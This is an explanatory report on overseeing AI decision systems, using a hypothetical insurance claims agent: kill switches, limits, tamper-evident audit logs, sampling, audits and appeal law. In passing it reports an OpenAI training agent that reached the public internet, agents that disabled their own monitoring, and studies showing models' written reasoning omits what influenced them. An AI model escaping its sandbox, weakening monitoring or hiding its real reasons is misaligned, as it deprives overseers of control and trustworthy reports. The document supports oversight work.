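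OpenAI published the 35-second figure in November 2026, along with *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company built the system to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. It covers the computing jobs that run models for OpenAI's research, so the services firm couldn't use it to stop a claims agent. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to intervene.

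That time can be much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet. Stan reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it within three more minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In the claims example, a delay of that length would cost £600,000.

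OpenAI detected the problem fairly quickly, and the delay came afterwards. Detection therefore matters more than the switch only once a firm has tested that it can halt its agent in a minute or so. After that, the firm should spend its effort on noticing faults sooner.

The firm can count refusals and reductions as they happen, but not errors, because it doesn't know which decisions are wrong. If all the extra errors in the example are wrong refusals or reductions, total refusals and reductions rise from 30% of decisions to 51%. The agent decides 200 claims every ten minutes, so the count for that period would rise from about 60 to about 102. An alarm set at 80 would almost certainly go off within the first full ten minutes, which would cut the loss to roughly £40,000.

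Chance alone would also set off this alarm about once every two weeks, if claims arrive independently. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms. After a storm, when hundreds of people claim for similar damage, refusals could jump without any fault. An automatic stop would then halt the agent just when claimants most need it, so the firm may prefer to have this alarm block only refusals and call a supervisor.

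### When stopping is difficult or harmful

Stopping an agent can't undo some of its actions. If the agent reports an honest claimant to a fraud database, other insurers may read the entry within minutes, and some may keep a copy after the firm deletes it. A wrong drug dose can do more serious harm. The firm needs a check before actions like these, because even a perfect kill switch only limits how many more people the system harms.

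Stopping a system can also cause harm. If an agency halts a system that pays benefits, people may miss their rent. A safer fallback would continue the last approved payments while staff check new decisions, although this overpays some people. An infusion pump that stops could deprive a patient of a drug they need, so holding a steady dose may be safer. The least bad option for a faulty automatic emergency braking system is probably to leave the driver in control and warn them that the system no longer works, because braking hard on a motorway or switching off without warning would be unsafe.

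People may also hesitate to stop a system that is probably fine, because everyone can see a needless stop and who caused it, while the harm from waiting is uncertain until it has happened. The firm can make the decision easier by working out the costs in advance. An hour's stop gives handlers 100 hours of extra work, which costs £3,000 at £30 an hour. An hour of running the faulty update costs about £202,000 more than normal. If the firm can find enough handlers, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1.5%.

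This calculation leaves out the harm that waiting does to claimants, but even if that harm were valued at ten times the cost of the handlers, the break-even chance would be only about 16%. A supervisor who thinks there is a 20% chance that something is badly wrong should stop the agent and investigate afterwards. The firm should put this rule in writing, and managers shouldn't punish people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

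A stronger remedy is to make stopping the default. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a policy under which OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window. Staff have to justify continuing, so a stop doesn't depend on someone being willing to order it. But the September incident shows that an automatic stop needs testing as much as a manual one.

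Kill switches help least against errors that are rare and steady. Suppose the agent misreads one kind of electrician's report and wrongly refuses an extra ten claims a day. The daily total of refusals and reductions already varies by about 46 in either direction by chance, so ten more would not set off an alarm. They would still cost claimants £8,000 a day, and after 15 days the loss would match what the faulty update cost them in 30 minutes. Finding such errors takes sampling, appeals and monitoring for gradual decline.

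### Limits on value, rate and scope

A preset limit restricts what a system can do even before anyone notices a fault. It can cap the value of an action, the rate at which actions take effect or the range of actions the system may take. Knight's $2 million limit would probably have prevented most of the company's loss if it had blocked orders, even though nobody yet understood the fault.

The £5,000 cap on each of the claims agent's payments prevents a single huge mistake, but a fault could still make the agent pay every claimant £4,999. At 20 claims a minute, that comes to about £6 million an hour. The firm therefore also needs a cap on the hourly total, just as the American trading rule requires thresholds for a customer's combined orders.

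A cap can also be too low. If genuine claims reach it every Monday, staff will get used to raising it and may do so when the payments are fraudulent. The firm should set the cap somewhat above the level reached in the busiest normal hour and let only a named person raise it, for a limited time and with a written reason.

Limits on rate can make a late discovery much cheaper. Suppose the firm holds every refusal and reduction for an hour before sending it, but pays other claims at once. If the faulty update runs for 30 minutes, the agent makes 150 errors. On the assumptions above, about 135 are refusals and reductions that the firm has not yet sent, and the other 15 are mistaken payments costing £12,000. The hold cuts the loss from £120,000 to £12,000 without faster detection or a faster switch, but everyone whose claim the agent refuses or reduces waits an extra hour.

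The firm can also limit the rate of change by applying an update to only 5% of claims at first, or one a minute. A fault that takes 30 minutes to notice then costs £6,000. However, the alarm described above needs 200 claims to detect a fault reliably, which takes more than three hours at this rate and costs the same £40,000. During the trial, the firm would do better to have handlers review each of these claims before the decision takes effect. At five minutes a claim, this requires five handlers.

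Knight had also released its update in stages, starting with a few servers. This didn't help, because no one checked that all eight servers had received the update, and the error had no effect until trading began under the new programme. A staged release is much less useful if the early stages don't test the part that can fail.

Limits on scope are the strongest, because they can rule out a kind of harm altogether. An agent without credentials for the fraud database can't report anyone to it. The firm could also deny the agent access to claims that involve injuries, or stop it from changing a claimant's bank details. It should enforce these limits through credentials, because an agent that is only told to leave the database alone can still write to it.

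None of these limits can detect a wrong refusal. An agent that wrongly refuses one person's £800 claim stays below every cap on value and rate, and the hour's delay helps only if someone reviews the file during it. A scope limit could protect that person by barring the agent from refusing or reducing claims, but the firm would then need about 31 handlers to make those decisions.

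## Audit logs

An audit log is a protected record of what the system received, decided and did, and of who intervened. If the claims agent wrongly refuses a claim and no limit or alarm catches the error, someone needs the log to find out why. Most software keeps some kind of log, but engineers usually design it for fixing faults. An audit log needs enough detail for a regulator or the claimant's lawyer to reconstruct a single decision without relying on the firm's recollection or cooperation.

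### What an entry must hold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank would need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template and settings it used, who approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies these details are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and e-mails. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose keeping approvals and waivers in the same time-stamped record as technical changes.

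The table shows an invented log entry for a refused claim, written when the refusal letter goes out. In this example, the insurer has authorised the agent only to pay claims in full, so a handler must approve every refusal.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 1,420,518; 3 June 2026, 14:20:16 |
| Decision | Refuse claim K-20931 (kitchen fire, £4,200) |
| Input | Claim form, six photographs and a five-page fire report, with a fingerprint of each file |
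| Data sources | Home insurance wording, 2025 edition; the claimant's policy record |
| Model and prompt | Claims agent 3.2; language model release of 14 May 2026; prompt version 41; model settings |
| Output | Cause: unattended pan. Negligence exclusion applies. Payable: £0 |
| Tool actions | Opened policy record; opened pages 1–2 of fire report; drafted letter |
| Limits in force | No payment above £5,000; no refusal without a handler's approval |
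| Authorisation relied on | Insurer's authorisation of 12 January 2026, payments in full only; refusal sent to a handler |
| Human intervention | Handler 17 opened the draft letter at 14:20:05 and approved it at 14:20:16; opened no other file |
| Previous entry's fingerprint | 9c41…e2 |

Suppose page four of the fire report gives faulty wiring as the cause. An investigator can see from this entry that the agent never opened that page, and that the handler approved the letter after 11 seconds without opening the report. If the entry recorded only "refused for negligence, approved by handler 17", the refusal would look properly reviewed. A similar record of what Cigna's doctors opened, and for how long, would do much to settle the dispute over the 1.2-second figure.

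Many logs omit the human role in a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs typically cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what.

A log should also show when something expected didn't happen. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European standards committee CEN, counts the absence of an expected change as an event. If the agent's fraud check times out, for example, the log should record the timeout instead of leaving the field blank.

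More detailed logs aren't always better. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international logging standard, points out that logging adds cost and can slow a system down, and that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Recording every file a handler opens is also workplace surveillance, so the firm should tell its handlers what it records and who can see it.

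Outsiders also need to know that a system exists before they can ask for its log. The Australian Government's voluntary guidance, *The 10 guardrails*, recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems as part of the records that let third parties check compliance.

### Protecting the log

A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. The first protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. If a manager reverses the kitchen refusal a week later, the reversal becomes a new entry and the original stays.

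The second is hash chaining, which makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different one. The chain works like this:

1. The software writes entry 1 and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It includes that fingerprint in entry 2, then calculates entry 2's fingerprint from the whole text, and so on.
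3. If someone later changes entry 1, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 2.

To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry. Someone who controls the whole log can do that, because computers calculate hashes quickly. The services firm can guard against this by sending the latest hash to the insurer every hour. Nobody at the firm could then rewrite an entry more than an hour old without creating a mismatch with the insurer's copy.

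Hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every decision. To find missing entries, the firm can compare the log with records from outside the firm. If its bank made 7,000 payments in a day and the log has 6,990 entries, the firm needs to explain the difference of ten.

The third protection is separate custody, which means the people who run the agent shouldn't also administer its log. The agent also shouldn't have credentials to alter the log or turn it off, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

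The firm also has to control who can read the log, which may contain photographs of people's homes and details of their finances. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft international standard allows third parties access only if they have permission, can keep the data secure and will delete it when they no longer need it. The firm would also be wise to record who reads the log.

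Logging can fail while the agent keeps working. CEN's draft of the international standard requires technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, for example what it does when the log's memory is full. The safest approach is for the claims agent to send no payment or letter until it receives confirmation that the log entry was stored. A logging fault would then delay valid claims, so the firm needs a second place to write entries.

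### What the law requires

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system after it goes on the market. Article 12 doesn't list what an entry must contain, except for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces. Logs for those systems must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance page, wrongly presents nearly the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems, and other companies could easily make the same mistake.

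Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both apply only to logs under the company's control. A deployer whose agent runs in a provider's cloud may control little of its log, so it should secure access in the contract. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires. As with Article 14, these duties don't apply yet and won't cover home insurance claims, so the services firm would adopt them by choice.

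CEN's draft European standard interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it was the approved version and was working within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without helping a claimant find out why the agent refused their claim.

The standards that would fill in the details aren't finished. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, went to a vote as a draft in November 2025. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, still listed both it and the European draft as under development.

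The European draft builds on the international one and is intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the original deadline and an extended one. By October 2026 they had completed only one standard, on quality management. A company that writes its logging rules now should expect to revise them.

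Finance has stricter rules. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, US brokers must keep many of their business records for three or six years. Since 2023 they have been able to choose between electronic storage that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing a record and storage that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The trail must show who made each change, and the broker must be able to recreate the original record from it. The services firm could copy either option.

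### How long to keep entries

Six months is too short for many disputes. In England and Wales, a claimant can generally sue for breach of contract for six years. The European draft is more flexible for hazards that could cause irreversible harm. The provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. An honest claimant whom the agent reports to a fraud database may not find out until another insurer turns them down two years later.

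Storage space is hardly an obstacle. At 10,000 decisions a day, six years of logs contain about 22 million entries. If each takes 50 kilobytes, excluding the photographs, they fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Data protection law is a more serious constraint on how long logs can be kept. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. An insurer has good reason to keep the record of a refusal for six years in case the customer sues, but less reason to keep photographs of a customer's home that long after paying the claim in full. It should set separate retention periods for refusals and payments and write down the reason for each.

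Deleting data from a hash chain would break it, so to protect both privacy and the log's integrity, the firm can keep the personal parts of each entry in a separate file and put only the file's hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the file and the chain stays intact.

A fingerprint can reveal data that is easy to guess. If the file held only a date of birth, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible date and find the match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, provided it deletes the number along with the file.

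### Stated reasons and real causes

A log entry can record the reason an agent gave for refusing a claim, but the real cause may have been different. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text in much the same way as any other, so it may leave out factors that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of the decision being made.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

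*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a later paper by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports more favourable results with harder hints, which models could exploit only by working through them step by step. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. This suggests that logged reasoning is more reliable for complicated calculations than for simple influences. But an unfair influence on a claim can be as simple as greater suspicion of certain postcodes, which an agent can act on without writing out any steps.

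Training could also make the reasoning less informative. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write reassuring text while behaving as before. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring them, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful for monitoring. The finding is mildly reassuring about those models, but OpenAI wasn't testing whether their stated reasons were true.

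All these models are older than the best ones now available, whose rates may differ. In the claims agent's log, the firm should label the stated reason as the agent's output, not as the cause of the refusal.

### Running the decision again

An investigator who checks a refusal by giving the same file to the same model may get a different answer, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't always prevent this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, mainly because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic. They fixed this by rewriting parts of the software, which a firm that rents a model from a provider usually can't do. The provider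 may also have retired the model by the time anyone investigates.

The log therefore has to contain the original output. Repeated runs can still help test what influences the agent. Suppose it refuses the kitchen claim in 180 of 200 reruns, but in only 120 of 200 when the investigator changes just the postcode. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the postcode matters, even if the agent never gives it as a reason. The test can't prove what happened on 3 June, but it is better evidence than the agent's explanation. Investigators can only run it if the log has preserved the exact input, prompt and model version.

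### Who reads it

An audit log doesn't stop a wrong decision, but handlers may take more care if they know it records which files they open. Some will still just open the file and click "approve".

A log is also useless if nobody reads it and acts on it, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 e-mails. But reading the claims agent's whole log would take staff about as long as reviewing every claim.

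Software can review agents' activity much faster than people can, and OpenAI offers developers automated monitoring of their agents. But according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, an agent may complete an action before the monitoring identifies a concern. Monitoring can also miss problems, so OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

A log is better than a reviewer for finding everyone affected by the same fault. A handler who corrects the refusal of the kitchen claim helps one claimant. Once the firm knows that the agent skipped most of the fire report, it can search six months of log entries for other refusals where the agent opened only the first two pages, and have handlers reopen those claims.

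## Review and appeal after deployment

An audit log helps only once someone suspects a fault, so a firm also needs ways to find wrong decisions that have already taken effect. The main ones are random sampling, performance monitoring, periodic audits and appeals. This section assumes that the claims agent is allowed to refuse claims by itself. As before, it gets 400 of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong, including 150 of its 3,000 refusals and reductions.

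### What a clean sample shows

The simplest check is to pick some claims at random and have handlers decide them again. Software should select the claims so that nobody can leave out awkward files. The handlers should decide each claim before they see the agent's decision, or they may just agree with it.

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample rules out any error rate at which so good a result would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is therefore the value of p for which

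> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the claims agent, at five minutes per claim.

| Clean claims in the sample | Error rate could still be | Wrong claims a day at that rate | Handlers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |

Even if handlers check 300 claims and find no errors, the agent could still be making 100 errors a day. The original agent, with its 4% error rate, would almost never produce a clean sample of 300. A typical sample would contain 12 errors, and the firm could then conclude only that the true rate was probably between 2% and 7%.

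The firm can pool samples from several days, so 300 clean claims a day add up to 3,000 after ten days. This works only while the agent and the mix of claims stay the same, so the count has to start again after an update.

The rule also holds only if handlers spot every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the limit rises to about 3/(nd). With the 30% catch rate assumed earlier, finding no errors in 300 claims would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 3.3%, or 333 wrongly decided claims a day.

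### Refusals, unusual claims and groups

A random sample of 300 claims contains about 210 full payments and 90 refusals and reductions. If those 90 are all correct, up to 3.3% of all refusals and reductions could still be wrong, or 100 a day. The firm learns more about the decisions that hurt claimants if it draws 200 of the 300 claims from refusals and reductions. If all 200 are correct, up to 1.5% could still be wrong, or 45 a day.

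A sample with extra refusals distorts the estimated overall error rate unless the firm corrects for them. Suppose handlers find ten errors among 200 refusals and reductions (5%) and four among 100 payments (4%). Dividing 14 errors by 300 claims gives 4.7%. But refusals and reductions make up only 30% of real decisions, so the better estimate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 4% = 4.3%.

Unusual claims need extra sampling too. Suppose 100 claims a day involve something the agent rarely handles, such as a thatched roof, and it gets half of them wrong. A random sample of 300 would include about three of these claims, and one or two errors among them wouldn't stand out from the rest. One handler could check nearly all 100 in a day. The firm should still keep part of its sample random to look for weaknesses it doesn't know about.

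Comparing the agent's decisions across groups can reveal discrimination, as can the bias tests that Wipro requires before deployment. The easiest way is to compare refusal rates for all claims, using the log. If the agent refuses 36% of claims from one district and 30% elsewhere, the firm has a reason to look further, but the district may just have more old wiring, which the firm's policies exclude. Comparing how often the agent refuses *valid* claims from each group is more informative, but someone has to decide the claims again to establish which were valid.

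That comparison needs a large sample. If the agent wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims from the district and 2% elsewhere, the firm needs about 1,140 valid claims from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One handler would need more than a month to review them. The firm also has to know which group each claimant belongs to, and insurers often don't record characteristics such as ethnicity. A district can serve as a rough proxy for some of them.

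### Monitoring for gradual decline

Performance monitoring tracks figures such as the refusal rate, the average payment and the share of decisions that handlers overturn. It can show drift, a gradual change in a system's performance or in the cases it receives. For instance, home batteries may start causing fires unlike any in the claims used to test the agent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends watching for drift and measuring performance against agreed metrics for as long as the system is in use (*Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*).

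Totals are a slow way to find a small fault. If misread electrician's reports lead to ten extra wrong refusals a day, as in the earlier example, the firm would need roughly six months of totals to distinguish the increase clearly from chance variation. By then, those refusals would have cost claimants about £1.5 million.

The firm would notice much sooner if it counted refusals separately for each type of claim. Suppose 40 claims a day include that kind of report, and the agent normally refuses or reduces 12 of them. Ten more would make 22, a number that chance alone would produce about once in three years. But if the firm watched 200 types of claim this closely, it would get a false alarm about every six days. Unless staff have time to look into each alarm, they will learn to ignore them.

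Some wrong decisions don't show up in a company's outcome data. A lender that refuses a good borrower never finds out that the person would have repaid, so its default figures cover only the loans it made and can't be used to count its wrong refusals. Errors in insurance claims are easier to find, because a handler can reopen the file and work out what the insurer owed.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but the Act doesn't set a sample size or a maximum error rate.

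Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report immediately after establishing a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

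A recruitment tool that illegally rejected women could trigger this duty, but one wrongly refused kitchen claim almost certainly wouldn't. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that never compares its decisions across groups may never have anything to report. Both articles depend on the Act's high-risk classification, so the delay to the high-risk rules postpones them in practice.

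### Audits that can end the permission

An auditor should decide whether the agent may keep working without a reviewer. Monitoring staff tend to treat last month's performance as normal, so they can miss a slow decline. An auditor can compare the agent's current performance with the test results the insurer relied on when it authorised the agent. The auditor can also check whether the kill switch works, whether the log is complete, and whether anyone acted on the errors found through sampling.

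The insurer should set the standard before the audit and apply it to the highest error rate consistent with the sample. For example, it might continue the permission only if fewer than 2% of payments are wrong. An auditor who finds no errors in 50 payments can conclude only that the rate is below about 6%, so the agent fails. With no errors in 150 payments, it would just pass. If the insurer used the observed rate instead, the firm would have an incentive to keep samples small.

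The auditor needs independence as well as a standard. In *Human review*, part of its audit material, the UK regulator ICO expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions, and organisations to document how they test for accuracy and bias. An auditor that the services firm pays and can replace may be reluctant to fail the firm. The insurer could appoint the auditor instead, but it too has little to lose from wrong refusals.

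How often to audit depends on how much a fault could cost between audits. If the misread reports began the day after a yearly audit and nothing else caught them, they would cost claimants £2.9 million before the next audit. With quarterly audits, the figure would be about £730,000.

A company can easily ignore an auditor who can only recommend changes, particularly when withdrawing an agent's permission to act alone means finding dozens of handlers. That permission should therefore lapse unless the agent passes its audit. The OECD says the bar for returning a system to use should be high if it has been shown to cause harm, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. Where no sound fix exists, the company should retire the system.

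### The right to appeal in Europe

When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception for a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. European guidelines finalised in 2018 add that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and can extend that by two months if necessary.

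People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know the reasons for it. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a woman was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough.

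These rights have a gap, because Article 22(3) covers a decision only if it is solely automated. A firm whose handlers approve refusals after 11.5 seconds may tell claimants that a human has already decided their claim and that they have no right to another review. Claimants would then have to show that the first review wasn't meaningful, which is hard without access to the log.

### California and Colorado

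Two American states will start applying their own rules on 1 January 2027. California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions.

California generally lets people opt out of automated decisions in finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer instead. Under *7221(b)(1)(A)*, as copied on the compliance website myctrl.tools, the reviewer must meet much the same standard as in California's definition of human involvement, and must also consider what the person appealing submits in support.

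An opt-out gives a person a different process from the start, whereas they can appeal only after being turned down. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that businesses don't have to offer either option for some admission and hiring decisions, if the tool solely assesses a person's ability to perform, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Insurance isn't among the areas California covers, so the kitchen claimant couldn't use this appeal.

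Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed its start to 30 June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) recounts. The new law drops the requirement to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Finding a system's faults therefore depends more on people complaining about their own cases.

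The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it in plain language, describe the technology's role and tell the person how to exercise their rights. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A handler who read only the agent's summary of the fire report would not meet these requirements.

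The words "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right considerably, but a company should find it hard to justify refusing appeals because of cost. In the example, a 20-minute appeal costs £10 in the handler's time and the average error costs £800, so an appeal is worth hearing if the chance that the decision was wrong is more than about 1.3%.

The law's exemptions limit the right to appeal even more. The law covers decisions about insurance claims, but treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. It also exempts health insurers and other bodies covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. The services firm is neither an insurer nor an insurer's affiliate, so it might owe the claimant an appeal that the insurer doesn't.

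Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company usually gets 60 days to correct it before facing enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

As of early December 2026, Coloradans don't yet have the right, and the details may still change. The attorney general published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. The attorney general had promised only to focus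 on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations urged stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law.

### Few people appeal

*How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes involving human experts only on appeal, after the system has made a first judgement. This would focus expensive human attention on disputed cases, much as appeal courts do. It works well if the people who receive wrong decisions are the ones who appeal.

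The largest set of figures on this comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance alternative to the US government's Medicare programme. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before covering it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those denials on appeal.

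That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with the reversals making up 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million denials that went unappealed would have been reversed. If they were as weak as the ones people contested, nearly three million more would have been. The real number is probably lower, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures don't separate automated denials from human ones. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF points out that even then, the patient may have waited longer for care.

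Appeal rates also vary too much between insurers to serve as a measure of quality. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which reversed 51% of those it reconsidered, or fewer than 1% of all its denials. Patients appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS. Every large insurer reversed at least half of the denials appealed, so CVS reversed about 10% or more of all its denials. This does not necessarily mean that CVS makes worse decisions than Kaiser, because its patients appealed 12 times as often. An insurer that judged itself by the number of reversals could improve its score by making appeals harder.

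The same problem would arise with the claims agent. Suppose 11.5% of the 150 people it wrongs each day appeal, and so do 5% of the 2,850 people whose claims it rightly refuses or reduces. Handlers would review about 160 appeals a day and uphold 17. The firm could report that 11% of appeals succeed, or that it reverses 0.6% of refusals and reductions. The true error rate is 5%, which the firm could find only by checking a random sample of those decisions.

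### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013, which compared claimants' records with their employers' records to find people who might have received benefits they weren't owed. When the records differed, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

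After lawsuits and public criticism, the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and the agency reversed 85% of those. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which the agency reversed 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to staff involvement. But a 44% reversal rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, and it suggests that many employees did little to check the system's findings.

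The agency completed this review in August 2017, so someone accused in the system's first weeks could have waited almost four years. Some people had filed for bankruptcy by then. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

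People accused by MiDAS had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money. An official could have exposed the problem in the first week by properly checking ten randomly chosen automated findings. Since 85% of these findings were wrong, the official would probably have found eight or nine errors.

### Decisions that can't be undone

The case for later review is strongest when the firm can correct a wrong decision. If the agent underpays a claimant by £200 and a handler sends the rest two days later with an apology, the claimant has lost little. Reviewing every payment before sending it would delay thousands of claimants to save a few from a small inconvenience.

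Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on how quickly it is corrected. Michigan could refund the penalties, but a refund didn't undo a bankruptcy. Other harm is immediate, as when a patient takes the wrong dose or the police arrest the wrong person, and a later review may lead to compensation but can't undo the harm.

Later review also misses most individual errors. If handlers check 200 of each day's 3,000 refusals and reductions, they will see about ten of the 150 wrong ones. Appeals at the Medicare Advantage rate would bring in about 16 more. Even if handlers judged all of these correctly, about 124 claimants a day would go without money they were owed, unless the firm used each error to search its log for similar cases.

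Staged release can address part of this problem. A firm can have people review every decision at first, then move to sampling once the results justify it, as in Utah's prescription pilot. During full review, reviewers can stop an irreversible mistake before it happens, and the firm learns the error rate without exposing customers to unreviewed decisions. The OECD also suggests deploying systems gradually as evidence about their risks emerges.

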